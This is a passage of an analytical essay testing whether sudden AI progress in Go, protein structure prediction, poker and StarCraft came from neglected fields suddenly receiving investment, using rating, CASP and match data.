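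Subtracting this and Christiano's 2 years for hardware leaves 8 to 10 years, assuming a pace of 200 Elo a year. At a full stone a year, or 230 Elo, the lower end falls to about 6 years. Christiano's figure of 10 years is therefore possible but at the high end, and he reached it partly because his errors offset each other.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo's progress look predictable. He said Elo was the obvious scale and asked whether the professional ranks were close together in Elo or only in handicap stones. He was also surprised by the claim that the self-taught program had gained eight stones. He said he would not be shocked if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

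Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed amount of Elo, not an actual handicap, so a gap of eight stones does not mean that AlphaGo Zero could give its predecessor an eight-stone handicap and still win half the time. He added that the graph behind the one-stone trend was drawn before AlphaGo, and so without hindsight.

DeepMind's handicap games suggest that the two kinds of stone do not differ much in value at the level of the older programs. A four-stone handicap raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 Elo points and Zen's by 525. Under DeepMind's rules, four stones gave a program three free moves, so each free move was worth about 175 to 200 Elo, compared with 230 for Christiano's stone. Still, Yudkowsky's suspicion had some basis. Although the trend predated AlphaGo, Christiano made his rough count of AlphaGo's stones afterward, and his estimate nearly doubled when he switched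 to Elo.

His other objection was that going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano had argued that the first AlphaGo was already within one or two stones of the best humans, because the professional ranks are close together. The ratings support Christiano on this point. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo, which puts Lee at about 3,500, though five games allow only a rough estimate. Lee was therefore about 360 points, or 1.6 stones, above the version that beat Fan Hui.

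But by the same estimate, Lee is almost 1,600 points above Crazy Stone, which equals nearly seven stones, or about eight years of progress at the old pace. Yudkowsky was right that this was a big leap. Christiano conceded this, saying he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the earlier programs had been 5 dan, which would make AlphaGo's leap even larger. He suggested that they might have earned the rank under narrow conditions, such as fast games. Grace reports general agreement that recent KGS ratings are a good measure of strength, and the versions of Darkforest without search played about 100 games a day there.

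He also has an argument about what caused the jump. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. A program can have 19 of the 20 insights its successor needs without being 95% as good. A field can therefore seem to progress slowly until somebody supplies the last missing insight, and more researchers would not necessarily make the progress smoother.

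Christiano defended the neglect explanation by pointing out that even the first AlphaGo, which he considered a prototype, had far more engineering behind it than any earlier Go program. Results from late 2015 partly support him. Darkforest and the new Zen used neural networks without a large team, and they played far below AlphaGo's level. If DeepMind had not worked on Go, programs like these might have provided some of the intermediate steps between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo.

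### What did people expect before AlphaGo?

Coulom, Crazy Stone's developer, said in a 2014 magazine article that programs might need another ten years to beat the best players. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar estimate in his book *Superintelligence* that year, based on progress of about one dan a year. Both extrapolations seem sensible given the ratings. A program that started at Crazy Stone's 2015 level and gained 200 Elo a year would have reached Lee Sedol's level in about 2023.

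The closest forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer. In 2011 he extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, about a year too early. His date was nearly right because DeepMind made up for several years of slower progress, so it doesn't show that AlphaGo was on trend. At one stone a year, his forecast required programs to be about four stones short of the top in 2011, but by DeepMind's ratings they were nearly seven stones short in 2015.

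Other experts expected faster progress. Brundage reports that he asked Michael Bowling about Go at a conference in early 2015. Bowling, who led work on a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said superhuman play would take five years at most. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard, a specialist in game AI, who said that experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort.

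This second report matters more for the neglect explanation because it concerns what would happen if effort rose. Coulom and Bostrom described where existing programs were heading, and even a reasonable forecast of that kind can fail when a company enters the field. However, Brundage collected these opinions after AlphaGo had won, in an essay arguing that the win was less surprising than people thought. He also noted that nobody had surveyed experts systematically.

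Expectations changed quickly after DeepMind's win over Fan Hui became public in January 2016. By March, users of two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky remembered the most accurate forecasters giving it only about 20%. The sites' overall figures don't show whether he was right about that smaller group.

### How much of the lead can effort explain?

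AlphaGo's team was many times larger than any one earlier team, but the earlier teams combined were not so small. Grace names nine Go programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. Many of these developers presumably had other work. Suppose that together they did the work of five full-time people, and that DeepMind's team raised the total to 25.

Suppose also that better software had been adding 100 Elo a year to the older programs, which is the half of the trend that did not come from faster computers. If progress is proportional to effort, 25 people would add 500 Elo a year, or 400 more than before. If some of their work is duplicated, as assumed earlier (λ = 0.5), they would add about 224 a year, or 124 more than before.

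If DeepMind's effort lasted two years before the win over Fan Hui, it would have added between 250 and 800 points. Running without the cluster, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points. On these assumptions, the extra people account for between a quarter and four fifths of that lead.

AlphaGo Zero gives a similar result. Its lead over Crazy Stone was 3,256 points. Subtracting 400 for two years of ordinary progress, 400 for better hardware and about 480 for inflated ratings leaves roughly 2,000. Four years of extra effort would have added between 500 and 1,600 points, again between a quarter and four fifths of that. The meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite supports the lower figures. The upper ones also assume that progress does not get harder as programs improve, which favours the neglect explanation.

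These shares depend heavily on the guess that the earlier developers did the work of five full-time people. If they did the work of 20, DeepMind only doubled the effort in the field. Even if none of that work was duplicated, the extra effort would have added 200 points by the time of the Fan Hui match, about a fifth of the lead.

The rest of the lead came from better methods, and DeepMind's own tests show that these could greatly improve play without a larger team or more training games. Silver and colleagues trained networks of several designs on the same set of games. Replacing the older design with a *residual network*, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, improved play by over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, the changes are worth around 1,200 points, or six years of progress at the old pace, though this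 may exaggerate the gain because the tests were between closely related programs.

Residual networks came from image recognition, which had far more researchers than computer Go, so part of the apparent gain from better methods in Go came from heavy investment in another field. This supports a broader version of the neglect explanation: few people had worked on applying modern neural networks to Go, and DeepMind paid a team to do it. But it also means that money and people in Go alone were not enough, because the same 20 people, hired in 2005, would have had neither residual networks nor GPUs that could train them.

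Effort and method are also hard to separate because finding new methods takes effort. DeepMind developed the value network by paying researchers to work on Go, and a field of part-time programmers might have taken years longer to develop it. A defender of the neglect explanation could credit DeepMind's effort with saving those years. The ratings don't rule that out, but they show that adding people and processors to the older programs would not have been enough to beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

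## Was protein structure prediction neglected before DeepMind?

DeepMind's rivals greatly outnumbered it when it first entered the CASP contest, in 2018. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed that year, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that dozens of academic groups, with researchers numbering in the low hundreds, were working on protein structure prediction. He put DeepMind's team at about 10 people. Only a handful of researchers worked on Go before DeepMind did, so protein structure prediction is a harder test of the neglect explanation.

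A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA. Measuring the shape takes months or years of laboratory work, so researchers have spent about fifty years trying to predict it from the sequence.

The academics probably also had more money for salaries. If 200 academic researchers cost $100,000 a year each, since many were students, and DeepMind's 10 cost $300,000 each, as assumed earlier, then the field spent $20 million a year on people and DeepMind spent $3 million. These figures are guesses, but the AlphaFold 1 paper lists 19 authors, and even if all of them had worked on the project full-time, DeepMind would have spent less than a third as much as the academics.

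### What governments paid for measured structures

A program that learns to predict protein structures needs measured structures to learn from, and taxpayers had paid for most of them. Scientists deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that anyone can download for free.

In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health started the Protein Structure Initiative, which funded nine centres to measure protein structures in large numbers. The agency's *What is the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI)?* gives a budget of $30 million for the first year and $265 million for the first five. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* (2013) puts the funding at about $70 million a year, or roughly $900 million by the time the agency announced it would wind the programme down. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) counts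 more than 9,400 structures from the programme. Japan had a similar project, the most expensive life sciences project its government had ever funded. *The impact of structural genomics* puts total spending on all such programmes worldwide at about $2 billion between 2000 and 2015. These programmes produced over 13,500 structures, at about $150,000 each.

The whole archive would cost far more to replace. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) estimates that measuring its nearly 90,000 structures again would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* (2017) gives a conservative figure of more than $13 billion, and is the estimate closest in date to April 2018, when AlphaFold 2's training data ends. If all 34 authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper had worked on the system for two years at the assumed salary, they would have cost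 about $20 million.

Scientists usually measured a structure to study that particular protein, so most of this spending was not an investment in prediction. The Protein Structure Initiative was a partial exception, because it aimed to measure representatives of many protein families so that computers could model the other members. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer, objected that many of its structures were irrelevant to biological function, and that a few hundred individual researchers would have used the money better. *The evolution of structural genomics* (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022) defends the Japanese project against similar criticism, arguing that deep learning later depended on having structures from so many families.

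The archive helps explain why the problem was solvable by 2020, but not why DeepMind was the one to solve it, since every academic group had the same structures. The new data also didn't raise CASP scores by itself, as the scores hardly moved for most of the Protein Structure Initiative's first decade.

### How scores changed at CASP

To calculate GDT_TS, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check how far apart the matching amino acids are. They count the percentage that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide) and take the average:

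$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

A score of about 20 is no better than chance. At 50 the overall shape is right, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a laboratory measurement, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) by Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest.

The best test of a method is its score on the hard targets, which are proteins that do not resemble any whose structure is known. The figures for 2016 to 2020 are medians from *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021).

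| Year | Best score on hard targets | Main source of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | almost flat | none |
| 2014 | slight rise | co-evolution |
| 2016 | about 40 | co-evolution and first deep networks |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold 1) | deep networks that predict distances |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) | a network that outputs the whole structure |

Co-evolution methods compare the same protein across many species. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one negatively charged and the other positively charged. If the first mutates to a positive charge, the two repel, and the protein may not fold unless the second mutates as well. Pairs of positions that tend to change together are therefore likely to be close to each other in the folded protein.

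Researchers had tried to use such pairs since the 1990s, but they looked at each pair separately, so they couldn't tell direct contacts from indirect links. From about 2010, new statistical methods largely fixed this by considering all pairs at once. These methods made little difference in 2014, because most of that year's hard targets had too few known relatives to compare, but their strength became clear in 2016.

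Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist at the University of Chicago, led the next advance. The co-evolution statistics form a grid with a number for every pair of amino acids, much like the pixels of an image. In 2016, Xu's group used a residual network, a type of image-recognition network later used in AlphaGo Zero, to turn this grid into a more accurate map of contacts. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi's essay on the 2020 contest, calls this the first real impact of deep learning on the field.

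Progress had already picked up before DeepMind took part. In 2018, AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold 1's advance was about 1.8 times the average gain between contests from 2012 to 2016. The second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the average amount. AlQuraishi advised great caution about this average, which covers only two gains, one of them very small. The academics' advance from 2014 to 2016 got far less press coverage than DeepMind's in 2018, but AlQuraishi noted that it was about as large.

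AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead of the trend than AlphaFold 1. Its median score over all targets was 92.4, and it gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas AlphaFold 1 had been best for about a third. On the hard targets, the median rose by 28 points in two years. If AlphaFold 1's 19-point gain was 1.8 times the usual gain, the usual gain was about 10 or 11 points, and AlphaFold 2's was nearly three times that. This comparison is rough because it mixes means and medians. The organisers found that year's proteins harder than those of the previous few contests, so easier targets can't explain the jump.

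The result surprised AlQuraishi, who had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. In 2018 he had predicted that the field would reach a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in 2020 he judged this to be about right for the next best group. The other groups' results show roughly where the field would have been without AlphaFold 2. They may even overstate the field's own progress, since by then the best academic groups had adopted many of AlphaFold 1's ideas.

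### What did AlphaFold 1 add?

A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu published a method that predicted the distance between two amino acids rather than only whether they touched. Some of AlQuraishi's colleagues expected it to win. For each pair, Xu's network estimated the probability that the distance fell within each of a series of ranges. The method then kept only the most likely range and passed it to a fairly simple program that built the structure. Zhang's group still predicted only contacts but had much more sophisticated folding software.

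DeepMind had apparently also come up with the idea of predicting distances, independently of Xu. AlphaFold 1 used the predictions more fully:

1. A network estimated the probability of every distance range for each pair of amino acids.
2. The program combined all these probabilities into a smooth function, whose value was low when a structure fitted the predictions. It also corrected the function against a learned baseline.
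3. It then adjusted the protein chain bit by bit to make this value as low as possible.

This direct method was simpler than what other groups were doing and what DeepMind had planned. The team had tried to assemble structures from fragments, but discovered halfway through the contest that the direct method was enough.

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from such simple ideas and half from the sophisticated engineering of the network that predicted distances. He also thought that a combination of Xu's and Zhang's methods might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. But because the two groups worked separately and in secret, he thought the field might not have seen that combination until 2020, about two years after AlphaFold 1.

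His half-and-half estimate is only an impression, but he drew from it the testable prediction that academic groups should be able to improve substantially within a short time, and they did. Before the 2020 contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built trRosetta, which outperformed AlphaFold 1 with a smaller network, according to *CASP14* (2020), an essay by a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group.

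Baker's and Zhang's groups said in 2020 that they had trained their models on roughly four GPUs for a couple of weeks. That is about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for AlphaFold 1's distance network. Once the ideas were public, academics evidently had enough computing power to use them.

AlQuraishi doubted that DeepMind would have found its simple method without the people and computing power to try many complicated ones first. If he is right, some of the half he credited to ideas also depended on resources.

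### Was AlphaFold 2 a product of ideas or resources?

DeepMind first tried to improve AlphaFold 1, but this stopped working. John Jumper, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020) that the team eventually hit a wall and changed its approach. More effort on the old design was therefore not enough. The new design, described by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, differed in four main ways:

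- AlphaFold 1 reduced the sequences of related proteins to statistics about pairs. AlphaFold 2 read the sequences themselves, using *attention*, a technique with which a network learns which parts of its input to combine.
- AlphaFold 1 predicted distances and then built the structure in a separate step. AlphaFold 2 was a single network that produced the positions of the atoms, so training could reduce the errors in the final structure directly.
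- AlphaFold 2 repeatedly refined its structure in three dimensions, with a form of attention designed so that it made no difference which way the protein was facing.
- After a first round of training, the team used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. It then trained a new network on the measured structures and the most confident of these predictions.

Academics already knew many of these ideas from published work, but nobody had combined them successfully. Attention came from machine translation, and other researchers had spent several years developing networks that handle rotation. AlQuraishi had published a single network that predicted structure from sequence, and so had John Ingraham and colleagues, but neither network was accurate enough to compete with the best methods.

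When Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 to measure their effect, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. This fits a large engineering effort better than a single idea. But the effort went into a new design, and spending more money on the old design would probably not have had the same result.

Better data was not DeepMind's main advantage either. The team helped build a new database of over two billion protein sequences, but released it publicly, and several other CASP teams used it. Leaving the database out lowered AlphaFold 2's mean score by only 0.4 points.

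The case that computing power mattered is stronger. AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, which, according to the Oxford essay, was about a hundred times what Baker's and Zhang's groups used. That estimate seems too high, since DeepMind put its hardware at the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs, or 25 to 50 times the four that the academics used. Even so, an experiment that took a month on four GPUs would have taken DeepMind about a day.

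AlQuraishi writes that his own academic group, for example, had been working for two years on refining structures in three dimensions, and that the heavy demand for computing power slowed it down. The Oxford essay estimates that computing for the whole AlphaFold 2 project, including experiments, cost several million dollars, compared with $34,000 for the final training run. The larger figure is little more than a guess, because it was made without inside information about how many experiments DeepMind ran.

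Some of DeepMind's computation turned out to be unnecessary. During the contest, AlphaFold 2 needed between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days to predict a single protein's structure, which puzzled AlQuraishi. It needed this much computation partly because it ran its main network several times on different samples of the related sequences. Jumper and colleagues later found that dropping the repeated runs made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

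Microsoft and the Chinese technology company Tencent also took part in the 2020 contest, and both could have paid for a few hundred GPUs. Tencent's public prediction server was good enough that 11 other groups submitted its structure for one difficult protein, sometimes with small changes. AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 on that protein, while the next best groups scored around 55. This comparison shows that a rich parent company was not enough to match DeepMind's result, but it can't rule out that DeepMind made a larger effort, because it is unclear how many people Microsoft and Tencent assigned to the problem.

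### Did drug companies neglect the problem?

AlQuraishi criticized the pharmaceutical industry most harshly. Novartis, Pfizer and their competitors employed hundreds of thousands of people, and protein structure mattered far more to their business than to Google's. Yet in his view they had spent virtually nothing on methods of predicting it, and the little work they did was for individual drug projects. He asked readers to imagine a drug company winning the ImageNet image recognition contest while no technology company had put any research money into the field. He argued that this would be absurd because technology companies fund basic research close to their business.

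The drug companies also had data that academics lacked. AlQuraishi says that for some families of proteins, the private collections of certain companies rival or exceed the Protein Data Bank. He dismisses the excuse that machine learning was not the companies' speciality, asking why it wasn't. He blames their narrow research for driving away the best people in machine learning.

He had no spending figures to support this and relied on his industry contacts. He acknowledged that a company might have had a secret system he hadn't heard of. But the CASP results are consistent with his account, since the companies that joined the academics at the top of the field were technology companies.

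It is less clear that the drug companies made a mistake. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that even AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a new drug comes after the stage at which a protein's structure is useful, and designing a drug molecule often requires more accuracy than AlphaFold 2 offered. A company that judged research by its effect on the next few drugs had good reason to leave structure prediction to universities. AlQuraishi argued that the companies should have funded it anyway, to build a strong research group and attract talented people. He argued that DeepMind's work had this kind of value for Google even when it had no immediate use.

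If drug companies had built such teams in 2010, the field would have had professional engineers and larger computers long before DeepMind arrived. They might have reached AlphaFold 1's level a few years sooner, though in 2010 they would have had neither residual networks nor attention. (Whether the older, smaller archive would have been enough for AlphaFold 2 is a separate question.)

### In what sense was the field neglected?

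A shortage of people cannot explain DeepMind's success. Take the toy model from earlier, in which skill rises with the logarithm of total effort, and suppose that 200 researchers had 2,000 person-years behind them when DeepMind began, about two years before the 2018 contest. In those two years they added 400 person-years and DeepMind's 10 people added 20. Progress should then have been faster by a factor of

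$$\frac{\log_2(2{,}420/2{,}000)}{\log_2(2{,}400/2{,}000)}\approx 1.05.$$

In the model, the extra people account for a 5% gain, but AlQuraishi measured an 80% gain. The model would produce a gain that large only if each DeepMind researcher did the work of about 19 academics.

Few people were applying deep learning to protein structures in 2016, so neglect in this narrower sense might still explain AlphaFold 1's gains. It explains AlphaFold 2's less well, because about half of the roughly 100 teams in the 2020 contest mentioned deep learning in their method summaries. DeepMind's bigger jump therefore came after many other groups had started to use the same general approach.

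The field did lack engineers. AlQuraishi observed that academic labs had almost no well-paid research engineers with training in software, and thought that much of AlphaFold 1's success came from the team's ability to train large models. Counting researchers doesn't reveal this shortage, because a field can have 200 biologists and students without having anyone whose job is to make a large network train quickly and reliably. AlphaFold 2 had many interacting parts, which suggests that such engineers mattered even more in 2020.

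Academics were probably short of computing power too, at least for experiments. They could reproduce AlphaFold 1 on a few GPUs, but they could not have tested as many versions of AlphaFold 2 as DeepMind did. Nobody has measured how much this slowed them. Tencent's and Microsoft's results suggest that computing power was not the full explanation.

In 2020 AlQuraishi considered resources less important than the talent of the people on DeepMind's team and the way the company organised their work, which differed greatly from how a university lab operates. Neither factor implies that the field was neglected, in the sense of having too little money or too few researchers. If he is right, a field with hundreds of researchers and billions of dollars' worth of data can still advance suddenly when a small, well-organised team arrives with better methods.

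## Do poker and StarCraft fit the explanation?

Unlike protein structure prediction, two-player poker did not gain even a small company team. When programs overtook the best human specialists in 2017, the leading research groups were at the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University. Facebook joined only in 2019, for the six-player game. Fast progress does not seem to have required a sudden rise in effort, because poker programs went from losing against professionals to beating them by a wide margin in about 20 months. AlphaGo took roughly as long to go from its first win over a professional to its win over Ke Jie.

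Almost all of this research is about Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards and bets over four rounds, while up to five shared cards appear face up. Bets have a fixed size in *limit* hold'em, while players in *no-limit* hold'em may bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin and that a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb.

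### A decade of poker contests

The Annual Computer Poker Competition started in 2006 with five entrants, three from universities and two working alone. The University of Alberta's program won and Carnegie Mellon's lost nearly all its matches, according to Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*. AAAI, the scientific association that hosted the contest, announced 28 teams from 10 countries for 2007, but the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) lists only 12 competitors for 2008.

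The newcomers were again mostly universities and hobbyists. In 2012 Slumbot, a program by the hobbyist Eric Jackson, won both two-player limit hold'em divisions. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, reports that Jackson used low-end machines and four months of computation, while Alberta had access to supercomputers.

The gains came mostly from better versions of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues at Alberta introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself many times. At each decision it works out what every available action would have earned, subtracts what its current mix of actions earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's *regret*. The next time it reaches that decision,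 it chooses among actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 10, raising 30 and folding a negative number, it calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead to that situation if the player had tried to reach it. Averaged over many rounds, the strategies approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In two-player poker, somebody who plays such a strategy and takes turns as dealer cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. CFR also needs far less memory than earlier methods, so researchers could apply it to much larger games.

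*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) measures how Alberta's limit programs had improved. *Exploitability* is the amount a strategy would lose per hand to a perfect opponent who knew it fully. The last column gives each program's average loss to Cepheus, the group's final program.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
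| PsOpti4 | 2003 | too slow to measure | 75 |
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Limit poker shows a jump in exploitability but not in losses to Cepheus. Those losses shrank gradually for a decade, while exploitability fell by a factor of 8 in the five years to 2012 and then by a factor of nearly 40 in two years. The second drop came from CFR+, a variant of CFR invented by Oskari Tammelin, a programmer with no university affiliation, and from a two-month run on 4,800 processor cores. Ordinary CFR can take a long time to return to an action that did badly early on, because the action's negative regret must first climb back above zero. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so it returns to the action as soon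 as the action proves useful.

The result, which the group first published in January 2015, was an almost perfect strategy. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not show that the strategy is imperfect. They imagine somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply. The outcome of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so at 95% confidence the smallest average loss that this player could detect is

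$$1.64\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds},$$

or about 1 mbb. Cepheus is just below that. No human match could have given stronger evidence, since the calculation covers every possible opponent.

Programs had reached the level of professionals at limit poker much earlier. Polaris narrowly lost to a human team in 2007 and beat another in July 2008 (Harris 2008, *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*). So effort did rise before programs passed the professionals, since the first contest was in 2006, but the increase came from many small groups. The group whose program passed the professionals had been building limit programs since at least 2003. Bowling and colleagues, comparing poker with draughts, write that "this slow progress is not for lack of effort". In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), Johanson, who ran the final computation,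 describes the solution as the product of a decade-long effort.

### The no-limit matches

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game, so CFR cannot go through all of it. Until 2016 the standard remedy was *abstraction*, which meant treating similar hands and similar bets as identical, solving the smaller game, and rounding the opponent's bets to the nearest size in that game. Moravčík and colleagues report that a perfect opponent could win over 3,000 mbb from each of four contest programs built this way, four times what the programs would lose by folding every hand.

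Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program, lost to a team of professionals in 2015. The later programs won:

| Program | Match | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | 4 professionals, two players per game | 80,000 | −91 | not statistically significant |
| DeepStack | Nov–Dec 2016 | 33 professionals, two players per game | 44,852 | +492 | over 4 standard deviations |
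| Libratus | Jan 2017 | 4 specialists, two players per game | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | about +48 | p = 0.021 |

DeepStack's margin is the largest, but its opponents were probably the weakest. The International Federation of Poker recruited them from 17 countries, asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, and offered prizes only to the top three. Only 11 finished. After a correction for luck, DeepStack led all 11, 10 of them by a statistically significant margin. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, the paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm object that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. Both points are fair, although Brown and Sandholm were rivals of the DeepStack team.

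Libratus faced a harder test. Its four opponents were leading specialists in two-player no-limit poker, and two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had also played against Claudico. The four played for 20 days and shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how well they did. Every evening the Carnegie Mellon team gave them a record of the cards Libratus had held that day. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards in only about a third of hands. All four still lost. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown recalled that the 2015 defeat had convinced players that programs were far from a threat, and that some did not believe anyone could beat top humans by such a margin.

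The method was the main thing that changed between 2015 and 2017. DeepStack and Libratus both calculated a new strategy for the situation on the table instead of relying on one worked out in advance for the whole game. This is hard because the right way to play one situation in poker depends on how the player would have acted in others, since that determines what the opponent can infer about the player's cards. Both programs therefore kept track of what the opponent could have expected to win with each possible hand, and looked for a strategy that gave the opponent no more than that. The two groups developed this independently. The basic technique had been published about three years earlier, but nobody used it in competition because early versions had done worse in matches than a cruder method.

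Brown and Sandholm tested how much this contributed by playing Libratus against their own earlier program, Baby Tartanian8. Spice and Froelich's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* reports that the earlier program won both no-limit categories in 2016. Using only its precomputed strategy, Libratus lost by 8 mbb (margin of error 15), so the two were about equal. With the new technique, it won by 63 mbb (margin of error 28). Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the runner-up in the 2016 contest by only 12 mbb.

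Libratus probably used much more computing time than Claudico, so the inputs did not stay constant. But its precomputed strategy also came from a supercomputer, and that strategy alone was no better than the 2016 champion. DeepStack needed only one graphics card to choose its moves in under five seconds. Computing power helped, but it does not seem to be what had been missing.

The number of people did not jump either. Two people built Libratus, and one of them, Sandholm, had already co-written Carnegie Mellon's losing entry in 2006. DeepStack had some links to industry. Two of its researchers were on leave from IBM in Prague, and IBM gave a faculty grant, but most of the team came from the Alberta group. Money was still tight at the contest. In *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, posted that November, Waugh (2017) apologised to competitors for late results and mentioned the work needed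 to stay within the organisers' budget.

In no-limit poker, effort rose about ten years before the programs overtook the professionals, and the sudden improvement at the end came from groups that had been working on the game throughout. Sudden improvement in another field is therefore weak evidence that somebody has just started to invest in it. A defender of the neglect explanation could reply that poker was neglected all along, and that a company could have reached the same point in 2012. That may be true, but it is different from claiming that new investment caused the sudden improvement.

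### Facebook and six-player poker

Pluribus was a joint project of Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, though the two overlapped because Brown was finishing his PhD at the university while working for the company. Facebook (2019) acknowledges that Pluribus incorporates large parts of the technology and code Sandholm's laboratory developed over 16 years. It also says the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power. The main advance was a search that looks only a few moves ahead and assumes that each player can then continue in any of four ways, three of which lean towards folding, calling and raising respectively. The program avoids strategies that rely on the other players playing in one fixed way, because they do badly in this search.

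In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. They came from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports that Pluribus won about $480 per 100 hands. With a big blind of $100, this equals 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Brown said this was roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players.

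The evidence that Pluribus is better than the very best individuals is weaker. In a second experiment, three professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of it. Darren Elias lost 40 mbb per hand with a standard error of 22, Chris Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20, and Linus Loeliger lost 5 with a standard error of 10. Each loss was less than twice its standard error. Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker, may have been its equal. In any case, Facebook added little effort when it joined, and machines had already surpassed humans at the two-player game by then.

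### StarCraft

StarCraft comes closest to what the neglect explanation predicts. Two players simultaneously gather resources, build bases and command armies, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. From 2010 academics ran yearly contests for bots playing the original 1998 game. The bots mostly followed hand-written rules, and they were weak. In the early 2010s the best of them ranked about D or D+ on a popular online ladder, where keen amateurs ranked C or B and professionals ranked A. In 2017 Song Byung-gu, a South Korean professional, beat four leading bots in a row in under half an hour.

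One of those four came from Facebook, so a company's arrival did not guarantee a jump. Facebook had about eight people working on its bot, CherryPi, which finished sixth of 28 in that year's main contest. Lone hobbyists wrote the top three bots.

DeepMind made a much larger effort. In November 2016 it announced a partnership with Blizzard, which makes StarCraft, to work on the sequel, StarCraft II. In August 2017 the two companies released an interface for programs and a large collection of anonymised human games. DeepMind's first learning programs could not beat even the easiest opponent built into the game. In December 2018, 16 months after the release, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each.

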